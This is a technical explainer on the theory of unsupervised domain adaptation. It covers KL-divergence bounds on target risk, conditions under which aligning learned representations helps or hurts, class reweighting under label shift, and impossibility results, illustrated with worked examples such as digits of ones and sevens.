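The equation replaces the search on the left side, over all distributions in the ball, with a search on the right side over one number, α, using only source data. Setting g = ℓ/α in the Donsker–Varadhan formula proves half of the equation, that the right side is an upper bound for every α. To prove equality, Hu and Hong construct the worst distribution. Except in a boundary case, it is the source density multiplied by $e^{\ell/\alpha}$ and rescaled, so examples with higher loss get more weight. They credit parts of this to earlier work by Hansen and Sargent, who used a penalised version of the problem in control theory, and by Ben-Tal and colleagues, who treated distributions over finitely many values. Hu and Hong's proof also covers continuous distributions and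 unbounded losses.

With the 0/1 loss, the dual gives the binary KL limit. For a source error of 5% and η = 0.1, the best α is about 0.72 and the right side is 0.173. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the problem also has a closed form when the loss is linear and the central distribution is normal. The loss is then normal too, and if its standard deviation is R, the worst case exceeds the source average by exactly $R\sqrt{2\eta}$. This matches Wang and Mao's subgaussian bound, so their bound can't be improved for such losses.

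The dual gives finite bounds for some losses that the subgaussian bound excludes. For example, a loss that is exponentially distributed with mean 1 on the source can average at most 1.21 on a target 0.02 nats away. Hu and Hong show that if $\mathbb{E}_S[e^{t\ell}]$ is infinite for every positive t, as it is for a lognormal loss, the worst-case average loss on the target is infinite for any nonzero limit on the KL divergence, however small.

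They also prove that a decision which minimises the probability of failure under the central distribution minimises the worst probability of failure over the ball. For classifiers, this means that the model with the lowest source error has the lowest guaranteed target error at any fixed η. The bound on the error rate is therefore a reason to depart from ordinary training, for example by penalising the divergence, only if training can change the divergence. Training an encoder can change it, because the divergence between the two domains' representations depends on the encoder.

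### What a loose bound can still do

Certifying a model requires a numerical value for every term of the bound and a result low enough to be useful. Researchers do this in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a randomised classifier's error on new data from the same distribution. There, the KL divergence is between two distributions over the network's weights. The learner chooses both and can often compute the divergence exactly, so tightening the last inequality is worthwhile. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) notes that Pinsker's inequality loosens the result significantly when the training error is near zero, and *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) inverts the binary KL by bisection instead.

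Under domain shift, a learner without target labels can't compute the joint divergence, and tightening the bound doesn't change that. Hu and Hong acknowledge a similar difficulty with their KL ball, since they know of no practical rule for choosing its size when distributions are continuous.

A training objective only needs a quantity that the learner can estimate and reduce, with some reason to expect that reducing it will help. Nguyen and colleagues use their bound in this way, and Wang and Mao describe their own theory as motivating the same strategy. The bound's values are too high, but that matters little here because every version of the bound falls as the divergence falls.

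How quickly the bound falls as the divergence shrinks depends on which version of the bound is used. In the dual, the best α is the rate at which the worst-case target error rises per nat. With a source error of 5%, that rate is 0.72 at a divergence of 0.1 nats and 0.22 at 2 nats. Reducing the divergence from 0.1 nats to zero lowers the worst-case target error by 12 percentage points, while reducing it from 2 nats to 1.9 lowers it by about 2. The choice of bound has also affected training in PAC-Bayes, where *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (2018) reports better performance from training models directly on the inverted binary KL than from minimising looser bounds.

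A smaller divergence lowers the limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself. In the ones and sevens example, the classifier gets worse in the version with the smaller divergence (0.136 nats, against 0.368 in the other).

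## Carrying the bound into a learned representation

Nguyen and colleagues apply their bound to representations because training can change the divergence between the representations of two sets of images, but not the divergence between the images themselves.

Write $\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}$ for KL(T‖S) between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, and $\mathrm{KL}_{z,y}$ for the same divergence between representations and labels. Wang and Mao use both in their Corollary 4.1:

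$$R_S(h)-\sqrt{2R^2\,\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}}\;\le\;R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\sqrt{2R^2\,\mathrm{KL}_{z,y}}.$$

As before, R without a subscript measures the spread of the loss. The left side limits how far the target risk can fall below the source risk, and only the divergence on the right side depends on the encoder.

### A shared encoder cannot increase the divergence

An encoder that treats both domains alike can bring them closer together but can't push them further apart. To see why, consider x, y and z together. The encoder draws z from p(z|x), which is the same in both domains and doesn't depend on the label, so

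$$p_S(x,y,z)=p_S(x,y)\,p(z|x),\qquad p_T(x,y,z)=p_T(x,y)\,p(z|x).$$

The factor p(z|x) cancels in the ratio of these densities, so the divergence between the triples is just $\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}$. We can also split that divergence into a part for z and y and a part for the inputs that produced them:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}=\mathrm{KL}_{z,y}+\mathbb{E}_{p_T(z,y)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x|z,y)\,\|\,p_S(x|z,y))\big].$$

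The last term is never negative, so $\mathrm{KL}_{z,y}\le\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}$. This is a case of the data processing inequality and requires no assumption about the labels, the kind of shift or the quality of the encoder.

The last term measures how much of the difference between the domains the encoder discards. In the earlier example, where only the first of 1,000 independent coordinates affects the label, an encoder that keeps only that coordinate reduces the divergence from 5 nats to 0.005. An encoder can also make an infinite divergence finite. If a new scanner prints a logo in the corner of every image and no training image has one, $\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}$ is infinite, but an encoder that ignores the corner removes this difference. Adding random noise also reduces the divergence. Two normal distributions with unit variance and means 10 apart have a divergence of 50 nats, and adding normal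 noise with a variance of 99 to both reduces it to 0.5.

Noise that strong may also hide whatever in the input predicts the label. In the extreme case, an encoder gives every image the same z. The representations then have identical distributions in the two domains, but the classifier can no longer tell a one from a seven, so the source risk term in the bound rises.

### What unlabelled images reveal

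A learner without target labels can't compute $\mathrm{KL}_{z,y}$ either. But if we write each joint density as p(z)p(y|z), the logarithm splits into a part that this learner can estimate and a part that it can't:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{z,y}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p_T(z)\,\|\,p_S(z))}_{\text{marginal term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_T(z)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T(y|z)\,\|\,p_S(y|z))\big]}_{\text{conditional term}}.$$

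This is the chain rule for KL divergence. In the ones and sevens example, suppose the encoder outputs only whether an image has a bar. The marginal term is 0.136 nats in both versions. The conditional term is zero if the distribution of labels given the bar is unchanged, and 0.232 nats if sevens have become more common.

The classifier's own predictions are an unreliable substitute for the missing target labels. Wang and Mao consider such pseudo-labels and warn that wrong ones can do harm. A classifier that fits the source perfectly assigns labels according to $p_S(y|z)$, so a conditional term estimated from its predictions would be zero whatever the true labels were. The true term is infinite if some representation can have a label in the target that it never has in the source.

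Reducing the marginal term can also raise the conditional term. In the version where the labels given the bar are unchanged, an encoder that ignores the bar reduces the marginal term from 0.136 nats to zero but raises the conditional term from zero to 0.046 nats. The conditional term rises because the probability of a seven given the representation is now the overall frequency of sevens, 50% in the source and 65% in the target.

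Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath explain the general mechanism in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. When several inputs share a representation, $p_T(y|z)$ is the average of $p(y|x)$ over those inputs, weighted by how common each is in the target, while the source average uses source frequencies. If the inputs have different label probabilities, the two averages generally differ, so a covariate shift in $x$ need not be a covariate shift in $z$.

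Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the conditional term could grow to infinity while training aligns the representations. It can't if $\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}$ is finite, because the data processing inequality implies that the conditional term in z can never exceed $\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}$. In the worst case, however, the conditional term grows by as much as training reduces the marginal term, and the bound doesn't improve.

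### Conditions that keep the conditional term from growing

Nguyen and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives conditions under which the conditional term is no larger for representations than for inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_T(z)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T(y|z)\|p_S(y|z))\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{p_T(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T(y|x)\|p_S(y|x))\big].$$

The right side doesn't depend on the encoder. Call it C. The bound on the target risk becomes

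$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+M\sqrt{\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T(z)\|p_S(z))+C\big]},$$

and the marginal term is now the only part under the square root that training can change. Nguyen and colleagues expect C to be small in any problem where adaptation is worth trying.

The main condition is sufficiency, $I_S(z;y)=I_S(x;y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of nats by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. With equal numbers of ones and sevens in the source, the uncertainty about the digit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Knowing whether there is a bar reduces it to 0.488 nats, so the bar carries 0.205 nats about the digit. An encoder that outputs whether there is a bar is sufficient because it keeps all of this information, while one that discards the bar loses it all.

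Nguyen and colleagues also assume that averaging the label probabilities over the encoder's random draws gives the correct probabilities for the input:

$$p_S(y|x)=\mathbb{E}_{p(z|x)}[p_S(y|z)]\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

This adds little, because sufficiency already implies it for almost every source input. If x carries no information about the label beyond what z carries, then $p_S(y|z)$ equals $p_S(y|x)$ for every z that the encoder is likely to draw.

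Finally, they assume that the ratio $p_T(x,y)/p_S(x,y)$ never exceeds some number N, which can be arbitrarily large.

The proof depends on how much log probability a label loses, under the source's label distribution, when we predict it from the representation instead of the input:

$$D(x,y)=\ln p_S(y|x)-\mathbb{E}_{p(z|x)}[\ln p_S(y|z)].$$

The average of D over the source is $I_S(x;y)-I_S(z;y)$, which is zero by sufficiency. D is also never negative, because $\ln p_S(y|x)$ is the logarithm of an average by the averaging assumption, and by Jensen's inequality this is at least the average of the logarithms. No pair of input and label is more than N times as common in the target as in the source, so

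$$0\le\mathbb{E}_T[D]=\mathbb{E}_S\Big[D\,\frac{p_T}{p_S}\Big]\le N\,\mathbb{E}_S[D]=0.$$

The target averages of $\ln p_S(y|x)$ and $\ln p_S(y|z)$ are therefore equal. Each side of the proposition is the target average of a $\ln p_T$ minus the target average of a $\ln p_S$. The $\ln p_S$ parts cancel when we subtract one side from the other, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_T(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T(y|x)\|p_S(y|x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_T(z)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T(y|z)\|p_S(y|z))\big]=I_T(x;y)-I_T(z;y).$$

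An encoder's output can't contain more information about the label than its input does, so the right side is at least zero, which proves the proposition. Under covariate shift, the conditional term for inputs is zero, so the conditional term for representations must also be zero, and the encoder loses no information about the target labels.

### Where the guarantee applies

A bounded density ratio implies overlap and a finite input divergence. If no pair is more than N times as common in the target as in the source, the average log ratio is at most ln N, which is only 13.8 nats even if N is a million. The proof needs only overlap. If D is never negative and averages zero on the source, it is zero for almost everything the source produces, and overlap makes it zero for almost everything the target produces too. Bounding the ratio is a stronger assumption. It excludes two normal distributions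 with the same variance and slightly different means, because their density ratio grows without limit in one tail.

The argument fails when the source and target don't overlap. *Support and Invertibility* discusses a common test in which models learn from plain MNIST digits and must then read MNIST-M, a set of digits laid over colour photographs. None of these colour images occurs in MNIST. In earlier studies, networks trained only on the plain digits still classified over 55% of the colour ones correctly, and networks that also learned from unlabelled colour images reached more than 80%. Adaptation can therefore help without overlap, but Proposition 2 doesn't explain why. Sufficiency on the source doesn't constrain how the encoder represents images that the source never produces, and $p_S(y|x)$ is undefined for them. An encoder with Gaussian noise can make the marginal term finite in such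 cases, but it may still give a tilted 1 the same representation as an upright 7. The rotated digits in Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments probably also lie outside the guarantee, at least at the steeper angles.

Even with overlap, N can be arbitrarily large only if sufficiency holds exactly. Under covariate shift, an encoder that loses ε nats of label information on the source can raise the conditional term by as much as Nε. Suppose one kind of image makes up 0.1% of the source and half of the target, a ratio of 500. The encoder drops a detail that matters only for these images, so the best prediction of their labels from z is 0.2 nats worse than the best prediction from x. The average loss is 0.0002 nats on the source, which would hardly be noticeable in training, but 0.1 nats on the target. A conditional term of 0.1 nats would allow the error rate to rise by 22 percentage points.

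When overlap and covariate shift both hold, a flexible model with unlimited source data needs no adaptation. The log loss is lowest when the model outputs $p_S(y|x)$ for every input the source produces. Under overlap, these inputs include all target inputs, and under covariate shift, the target has the same conditional probabilities as the source. Ordinary training therefore gives the best possible model for the target, however different the input frequencies are. *Support and Invertibility* concludes that overlap is sufficient for transfer and that equal densities are unnecessary. Given enough data, ordinary training can therefore already solve the case in which Proposition 2 makes the conditional term zero.

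Alignment can still help when data is limited. In a source sample of 10,000 images, only about ten are of the kind that makes up 0.1% of the source and half of the target, which may be too few to learn from. If the encoder gives these images the same representations as more common images with the same labels, the classifier can apply what it learned from thousands of other examples. A penalty on the marginal term encourages such overlap in z, but without target labels it can't ensure that the images it brings together have the same label.

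A restricted model can benefit as well. A straight line fitted to a curve is most accurate where source examples are dense, so it may be inaccurate where most of the target lies. Features that place target examples among the dense source examples would reduce this error. The classical remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each source example by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ so that the model fits best where the target is dense. *Support and Invertibility* notes that the resulting estimates have high variance when some inputs are rare in the source. In the example above, ten images would each have a weight of about 500 and together make up half of the total weight. Alignment avoids these weights, but Proposition 2 doesn't show that it does better, because the proposition compares exact distributions, not finite samples.

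### Low training loss without sufficiency

Nguyen and colleagues argue that training promotes sufficiency. The expected log loss is at least $H_S(y|z)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once z is known, and $I_S(z;y)=H_S(y)-H_S(y|z)$. Minimising the expected loss therefore requires the encoder to keep information about the label. In the ones and sevens example the minimum is 0.488 nats, which a model can reach only if its encoder preserves information about the bar.

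Wang and Mao object that this may not happen in practice, because a network can lower its training loss by memorising the labels. Let W stand for the classifier's weights, which depend on the training sample. For a training example with representation z and label y, their Equation 6 gives the expected log loss as

$$H(y|z)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(y|z,W)\,\|\,\hat p(y|z,W))\big]-I(W;y|z).$$

The derivation starts with H(y|z,W), the loss of a classifier that uses z and W as well as possible. A less accurate classifier $\hat p$ adds the KL term. H(y|z,W) equals H(y|z) minus I(W;y|z), the information about this example's label that the weights contain beyond what z provides. The loss can therefore fall because the weights store more about the training labels, while H(y|z) stays high. Wang and Mao expect this especially in large models. If it happens, sufficiency fails and Proposition 2 no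 longer limits the conditional term.

In an extreme case, an encoder discards the bar and records only the pattern of stray specks on each image. The specks are unrelated to the digit, so H(y|z) is 0.693 nats and the encoder has lost all the label information. But if every training image has a different pattern, a large classifier can memorise which pattern goes with which label and reduce the training loss to zero. If the specks also have the same distribution in both domains, the marginal term is zero. Training has then fully minimised both quantities, but the classifier can only guess on new images.

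Held-out source data can reveal this failure. The labels of held-out images haven't influenced the weights, so the memorisation term vanishes and the expected loss is at least H(y|z). An expected held-out loss of 0.05 nats therefore means that the encoder has discarded at most 0.05 nats of label information on the source. It may have discarded more on the target, where inputs that are rare in the source may be common. Wang and Mao propose a regulariser that limits label memorisation during training.

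Penalising the marginal term can also prevent sufficiency, even with unlimited data. Suppose training minimises the source log loss plus β times the marginal term. In the ones and sevens example, the total is 0.488 + 0.136β for an encoder that records whether there is a bar and 0.693 for one that discards this information. Once β exceeds about 1.5, the encoder that discards it has the lower total. A sufficient encoder must distinguish images with a bar from those without, and the proportion of images with a bar differs between the domains, so its marginal term is at least 0.136 nats.

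### Replacing the conditional term with the joint optimal error

Wang and Mao's Theorem 4.2 gives a different bound, which has no conditional term and doesn't require sufficiency. It applies to symmetric losses that obey the triangle inequality, ℓ(a,b) ≤ ℓ(a,c) + ℓ(c,b). The 0/1 loss does, because if a and b are different labels, c must differ from at least one of them. The log loss does not. For the 0/1 loss, the theorem gives

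$$R_T(h)-R_S(h)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x)\|p_S(x))}+\lambda^*,\qquad \lambda^*=\min_{h'}\big[R_S(h')+R_T(h')\big].$$

The joint optimal error, λ*, is the smallest sum of source and target risk that any single model in the class can reach, and h* is the model that reaches it. If h misclassifies a target image, then either h disagrees with h* or h* is wrong too. The target error of h is therefore at most the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target, plus the target error of h*. Whether two models disagree on an image doesn't depend on its true label, so their disagreement rate can differ between the domains by at most the square-root term, which involves only the inputs. On the source, the models disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the theorem. *Support and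 Invertibility* describes an earlier bound of this form by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which has, in place of the KL term, the largest change between domains in how often any two models in the class disagree.

The joint optimal error λ* can be small even when the conditional term is infinite. Suppose 1% of target images have a label that never occurs with such images in the source, and one model classifies everything else correctly in both domains. The conditional term is then infinite, but λ* is at most 0.01.

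When labels are noisy, λ* can be large even if the conditional term is zero. In the version of the ones and sevens example where the distribution of labels given the bar is the same in both domains, the best rule using the bar is wrong on 20% of source images and 23% of target images, so λ* is 0.43. The theorem limits the target error to 0.20 + 0.26 + 0.43 = 0.89, while the bound based on the joint divergence is 0.46.

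Wang and Mao also extend the theorem to losses that satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor. For the squared error the factor is 2, and the limit on the target risk becomes four times the source risk, plus twice the square-root term, plus 4λ*. Even when the input distributions are identical, this limit is at least four times the source risk. The squared difference between two models' predictions must still be subgaussian.

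We can't observe λ* without target labels, because it includes a target risk. Wang and Mao point out that if the class of models is large enough, some model in it may have almost no error in either domain, which would make λ* close to zero. But unlabelled data can't confirm that such a model exists, and even if one does, training may not find it.

When the theorem is applied to inputs, both λ* and the KL term are fixed. Training can reduce the KL term only if we apply the theorem to representations, and λ* then covers only the classifiers that work from the encoder's output. *Support and Invertibility* proves that this restricted λ* is never smaller than the original, because the models that use one encoder are a subset of all the models. This λ* can grow while training brings the domains together. If the encoder ignores the bar, the square-root term falls from 0.26 to zero, but λ* rises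 from 0.43 to 0.85, because the best remaining rule is to answer "seven" every time. The source error also rises in this case, from 20% to 50%, so the learner would have a warning, but in other cases λ* can rise without any increase in source error.

Researchers who have target labels can partly check what happened to λ*. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath trained encoders with an adversarial method, in which a second network is trained to tell the domains apart. They then froze each encoder and fitted a new classifier to the target labels. These classifiers did almost as well as networks trained entirely on labelled target data, so the encoders had kept most of the information needed to classify target digits. But λ* is small only if one classifier does well in both domains, and a classifier fitted only to the target may make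 many errors on the source.

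## When aligning the domains raises target error

A classifier can make no errors on the source domain and still be wrong on every target input, even when its representations have exactly the same distribution in both domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a small example in which the encoder maps each target class onto the opposite source class. Alignment can also cause errors when labels have different frequencies in the two domains, or when the encoder discards details that matter only in the target.

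### Swapped classes

In the example of Zhao and colleagues, every input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is right about every input in both domains, so the joint optimal error λ* is zero. The encoder adds 1 to numbers up to 0 and subtracts 1 from positive numbers:

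| Inputs | Label | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Source, −1 to −1/2 | 0 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Source, −1/2 to 0 | 1 | 1/2 to 1 |
| Target, 1 to 3/2 | 1 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Target, 3/2 to 2 | 0 | 1/2 to 1 |

Both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the marginal term is zero. But each value of the representation has one label in the source and the opposite label in the target. Any classifier is therefore wrong in exactly one domain at each value, and its two error rates add up to 1. A classifier with no source errors has a target error of 100%, and λ* has risen from 0 to 1.

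The damage appears in the conditional term, which is infinite because the source never gives a representation the label it has in the target. Flipping 1% of labels in each domain at random makes the term finite, at 0.98 ln 99, or 4.5 nats. The best source classifier then has a source error of 1% and a target error of 99%, the largest that the binary KL bound allows. The bound based on the joint divergence is therefore correct, but the learner can't measure the conditional term, which accounts for the high target error.

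Proposition 2 of Nguyen and colleagues, which guarantees that the conditional term doesn't grow, doesn't apply to this example because it assumes overlap and the two intervals share no points. Many standard test problems also lack overlap. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) points out that no image belongs to both MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

The training objective does not rule out this encoder, even if it seems contrived. A different encoder could map each target input x to 2 − x, reversing the order of the target inputs so that the labels agree and one classifier is right everywhere. Both encoders have a marginal term of zero and allow a source error of zero, so the objective has the same value for both. A network might still learn one rather than the other because of its architecture or how it is trained. The reversing encoder, for instance,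 needs fewer changes of direction if we draw both as continuous curves. But if the target labels were the other way round, the reversing encoder would be the harmful one, and the unlabelled data would be identical.

### Different label frequencies

Suppose every image shows a one or a seven, and sevens make up half of the source images but 90% of the target images. If the representations have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them predicts "seven" equally often in both. A classifier with no source errors therefore predicts "seven" for half of the target images, so at least 40% of target images must be sevens that it labels as ones.

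The same reasoning gives a limit for imperfect alignment. The frequency of a classifier's answers can differ from the frequency of the true labels by no more than its error rate, and the frequency of its answers can differ between domains by no more than the total variation between the representations. Therefore

$$R_S(h)+R_T(h)\;\ge\;\mathrm{TV}(p_T(y),p_S(y))-\mathrm{TV}(p_T(z),p_S(z)),$$

where both risks are error rates. In the example the first term on the right is 0.4, so a classifier can be right everywhere only if the total variation between the representations is at least 0.4.

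KL divergence has a similar minimum. Splitting the joint divergence by label first gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{z,y}=\mathrm{KL}(p_T(y)\|p_S(y))+\mathbb{E}_{p_T(y)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T(z|y)\|p_S(z|y))\big].$$

The encoder can't change the label frequencies, so the joint divergence is at least 0.368 nats in any representation, and the upper bound that Pinsker's inequality gives on the rise in error never falls below 0.429. The actual error can be much lower. For example, an encoder that outputs the correct digit in both domains makes no errors, although its marginal term is 0.368 nats and its conditional term is zero. Aligning the domains perfectly while keeping the source error at zero would lower the marginal term to zero, but it would make the conditional term infinite and raise the target error to at least 40%.

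Whether the harm from alignment shows up in the source error depends on how much the two domains overlap. Suppose both contain the same images of ones and sevens, but sevens make up half of the source and 90% of the target. A shared encoder then gives each digit the same distribution of representations in both domains. A 50:50 mixture of these two distributions can equal a 90:10 mixture only if the distributions are identical, so perfect alignment would make ones and sevens indistinguishable and raise the source error to 50%. If the target digits are instead tilted and never occur in the source, the encoder can align the domains by placing four ninths of the tilted sevens among the ones, without causing any source errors.

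In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath removed whole classes of digits from the target and left the source unchanged. Networks trained with adversarial alignment did steadily worse as the label frequencies in the two domains moved further apart, even though the source still contained everything in the target.

### The Jensen–Shannon lower bound

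Zhao and colleagues state their own limit in terms of the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. To compute it, take the distribution M halfway between P and Q and average the KL divergences from M:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

With logarithms to base 2, this lies between 0 and 1. If the JS divergence between the label distributions is at least as large as that between the representations, their Theorem 4.3 gives

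$$R_S(h)+R_T(h)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(p_S(y),p_T(y))}-\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(p_S(z),p_T(z))}\Big)^2.$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which the square root of the JS divergence obeys. The distance between source and target labels is at most the sum of three distances: from source labels to the classifier's source predictions, from those to its target predictions, and from those to the target labels. The first and last are each at most the square root of the error rate in that domain. The second is at most the distance between the source and target representations, by the data processing inequality.

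For label frequencies of 50:50 and 90:10, the JS divergence is 0.147 bits, so with perfect alignment the two errors must add up to at least 0.073, compared with 0.4 from the total variation argument. With perfect alignment, the total variation lower bound is always at least twice as large, because the JS divergence in bits never exceeds total variation. Both lower bounds are zero in the swapped-classes example, because both labels are equally common in both domains, yet the errors add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own bound.

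*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem from two classes to any number, and to methods that align the representations together with the classifier's predictions. Adding predicted labels to the alignment therefore doesn't avoid the limit. Zhao and colleagues show that giving each domain its own encoder doesn't avoid it either.

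Zhao and colleagues conclude that if label frequencies differ significantly, minimising the source error and the divergence between representations "will only increase the target error". Their theorem doesn't support so strong a statement, because it only sets a minimum for the error, and alignment can still help a model whose error is far above that minimum. If the frequencies change from 50:50 to 55:45, a model with perfect alignment and no source errors must misclassify at least 5% of the target images. An error near that minimum would be a large improvement for a network that misclassifies most of them. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests on digits, target accuracy rose quickly at first and then declined slowly as training continued.

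### Reweighting the classes

Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose aligning the target with a reweighted source, in which each example with label $y$ has weight $w_y=p_T(y)/p_S(y)$. Here, each 7 counts 1.8 times and each 1 counts 0.2 times. The weighted source has the same label frequencies as the target, so the divergence for an encoder that outputs the correct digit falls from 0.368 nats to zero.

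Their assumption, generalised label shift, is that representations have the same distribution in both domains once we know the label:

$$p_S(z|y)=p_T(z|y)\quad\text{for every label } y.$$

Generalised label shift assumes that, within each class, the encoder's features have the same distribution in both domains. Ordinary label shift assumes this of the inputs themselves, which is clearly false when one domain's digits are upright and the other's are tilted. Under the generalised assumption, tilted sevens can look different from upright ones as long as the encoder represents them alike. A classifier's error rate on each class is then the same in both domains, so its target error can be no higher than its source error on the worst class, whatever the class frequencies in the target domain. An encoder that gives every image the same representation also satisfies the assumption, but its source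 error on the worst class would be high.

The weights depend on target label frequencies, which the learner doesn't know, but under generalised label shift it can work them out. In the ones and sevens example, the classifier that looks for a bar answers "seven" for 84% of target images and "one" for 16%. On the source, the learner can count how often each answer goes with each true label. The unknown weights must satisfy

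$$0.45\,w_7+0.15\,w_1=0.84,\qquad 0.05\,w_7+0.35\,w_1=0.16.$$

The solution is $w_7=1.8$ and $w_1=0.2$, which is correct if sevens have risen to 90%. Solving such equations directly can be unstable with finite samples, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues find the best-fitting non-negative weights instead.

In the other version of the example, bars become more common but the chance of a seven given the bar doesn't change. The classifier gives each answer as often as in the first version, so the equations give the same estimated weights. But sevens now make up only 65% of the target, and the correct weights are 1.3 and 0.7. If the learner retrains the classifier with the estimated weights, the rule with the lowest weighted error is to answer "seven" every time. That rule lowers the target error from 12% to 10% in the first version but raises it from 23% to 35% in the second.

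Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, found the same difficulty in a different method, reweighting source examples to match the target's inputs. They describe pairs of tasks whose data the learner cannot tell apart, where reweighting greatly reduces error in one task and greatly increases it in the other.

Class weights also can't repair swapped classes. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the method correctly estimates that both weights are 1, and the reweighted source matches the target perfectly while every target prediction is wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that reweighted alignment implies generalised label shift if the representation space divides into one region per label, with the same regions holding for both domains. No such division exists in the swapped example, but detecting this requires target labels. *Limitations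 of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) describes other ways alignment can fail even when label frequencies and the distribution of labels given inputs are unchanged.

### Lost information and missing overlap

Zhao and colleagues' encoder swaps the classes, but it keeps everything needed to label each domain separately. An encoder can also discard that information in the target alone. In an example by Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, inputs are points in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 in the upper half. Source points lie only in the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points lie only in the other two. The encoder keeps only one coordinate.

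Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains, so the marginal term is zero whichever one the encoder keeps. Each also predicts the source labels perfectly, because the upper source points are all on the left. But in the target the upper points are all on the right, so keeping the vertical coordinate gives a target error of zero, while keeping the horizontal coordinate gives 100%. So even when a good encoder that aligns the domains perfectly exists, the learner may have no way to identify it.

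To measure such losses, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath compare the true target risk with the risk the classifier would have if each target representation had source labels:

$$\eta=\mathbb{E}_{p_T(z)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p_T(y|z)}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{p_S(y|z)}[\ell]\Big].$$

This error is 1 for the encoder that keeps the horizontal coordinate, if its classifier fits the source. Pinsker's inequality limits the error to at most M times the square root of half the conditional term. Under covariate shift, the error is zero for an invertible encoder, one whose input can be recovered from its output. But such an encoder leaves the KL divergence between the domains unchanged, so it can't align them. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath suggest training the encoder so that a second network can reconstruct the input, though they only conjecture that this keeps η small.

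They also prove a bound that mainly penalises a lack of overlap:

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_S[w(z)\,\ell]+M\,d_{\mathrm{supp}}+\eta.$$

The weight w(z) is the ratio of target to source density where the source density is at least a chosen ε, and 1 elsewhere. The term $d_{\mathrm{supp}}$ integrates the amount by which the target density exceeds the source density where the source density is below ε. For the hospital that adds a new scanner producing 10% of its images, $d_{\mathrm{supp}}$ is 0.10 if the encoder keeps the new images distinct and ε is small enough. If the model makes no errors on the old scanners and η is zero, the bound on the target error is 10%. The first two terms of the bound are observable, but η is not.

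### What no algorithm can guarantee

Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift and a small λ* together don't guarantee success for any algorithm without target labels, whether or not it aligns the domains. The square is an example of this, since one rule labels both domains perfectly. They also prove that success isn't guaranteed under covariate shift when the available classifiers can barely distinguish the two input distributions.

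An example with 200 evenly spaced points on a line shows how the second combination fails. The points alternate between the target and the source, and all target points have the label 1 and all source points the label 0. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point belongs to both domains. The available classifiers assign 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, so two of them disagree only on an interval. The shares of the two domains that fall in any interval differ by at most one percentage point. But the errors of any threshold classifier in the two domains add up to at least 99%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) uses a smaller version of this example to make the same point.

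KL divergence on the inputs detects the problem, because it is infinite when the domains share no points. KL divergence on the representations may miss it if the encoder is probabilistic. When the encoder adds Gaussian noise much wider than the gaps between points, the two distributions of representations become almost identical and the marginal term is close to zero.

Ben-David and colleagues note that giving each target point a tiny probability in the source would restore overlap without changing the outcome, because a source sample of ordinary size would contain almost none of these points. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. It also identified settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, so such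 data can provably help.

These are worst-case results, and real problems may be easier. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study the average case instead. They assume covariate shift and a learner who knows how likely each combination of source distribution, target distribution and labelling rule is. The best strategy is then to keep the labelling rules that fit the data, weight each by its probability, and choose the label with the most weight for each target input. The uncertainty that remains in this vote, measured by its average entropy U, gives a lower bound on the risk. With two classes and U in bits, no learner's risk can be below

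$$\frac{U^2}{4}+(e^*)^2,$$

where e* is the risk of the best strategy. In the square example, suppose the learner considers the rules based on the horizontal and vertical coordinates equally likely. They disagree on every target input, so U is 1 bit, e* is 0.5 and the bound is 0.5. No algorithm can do better than a coin toss on average.

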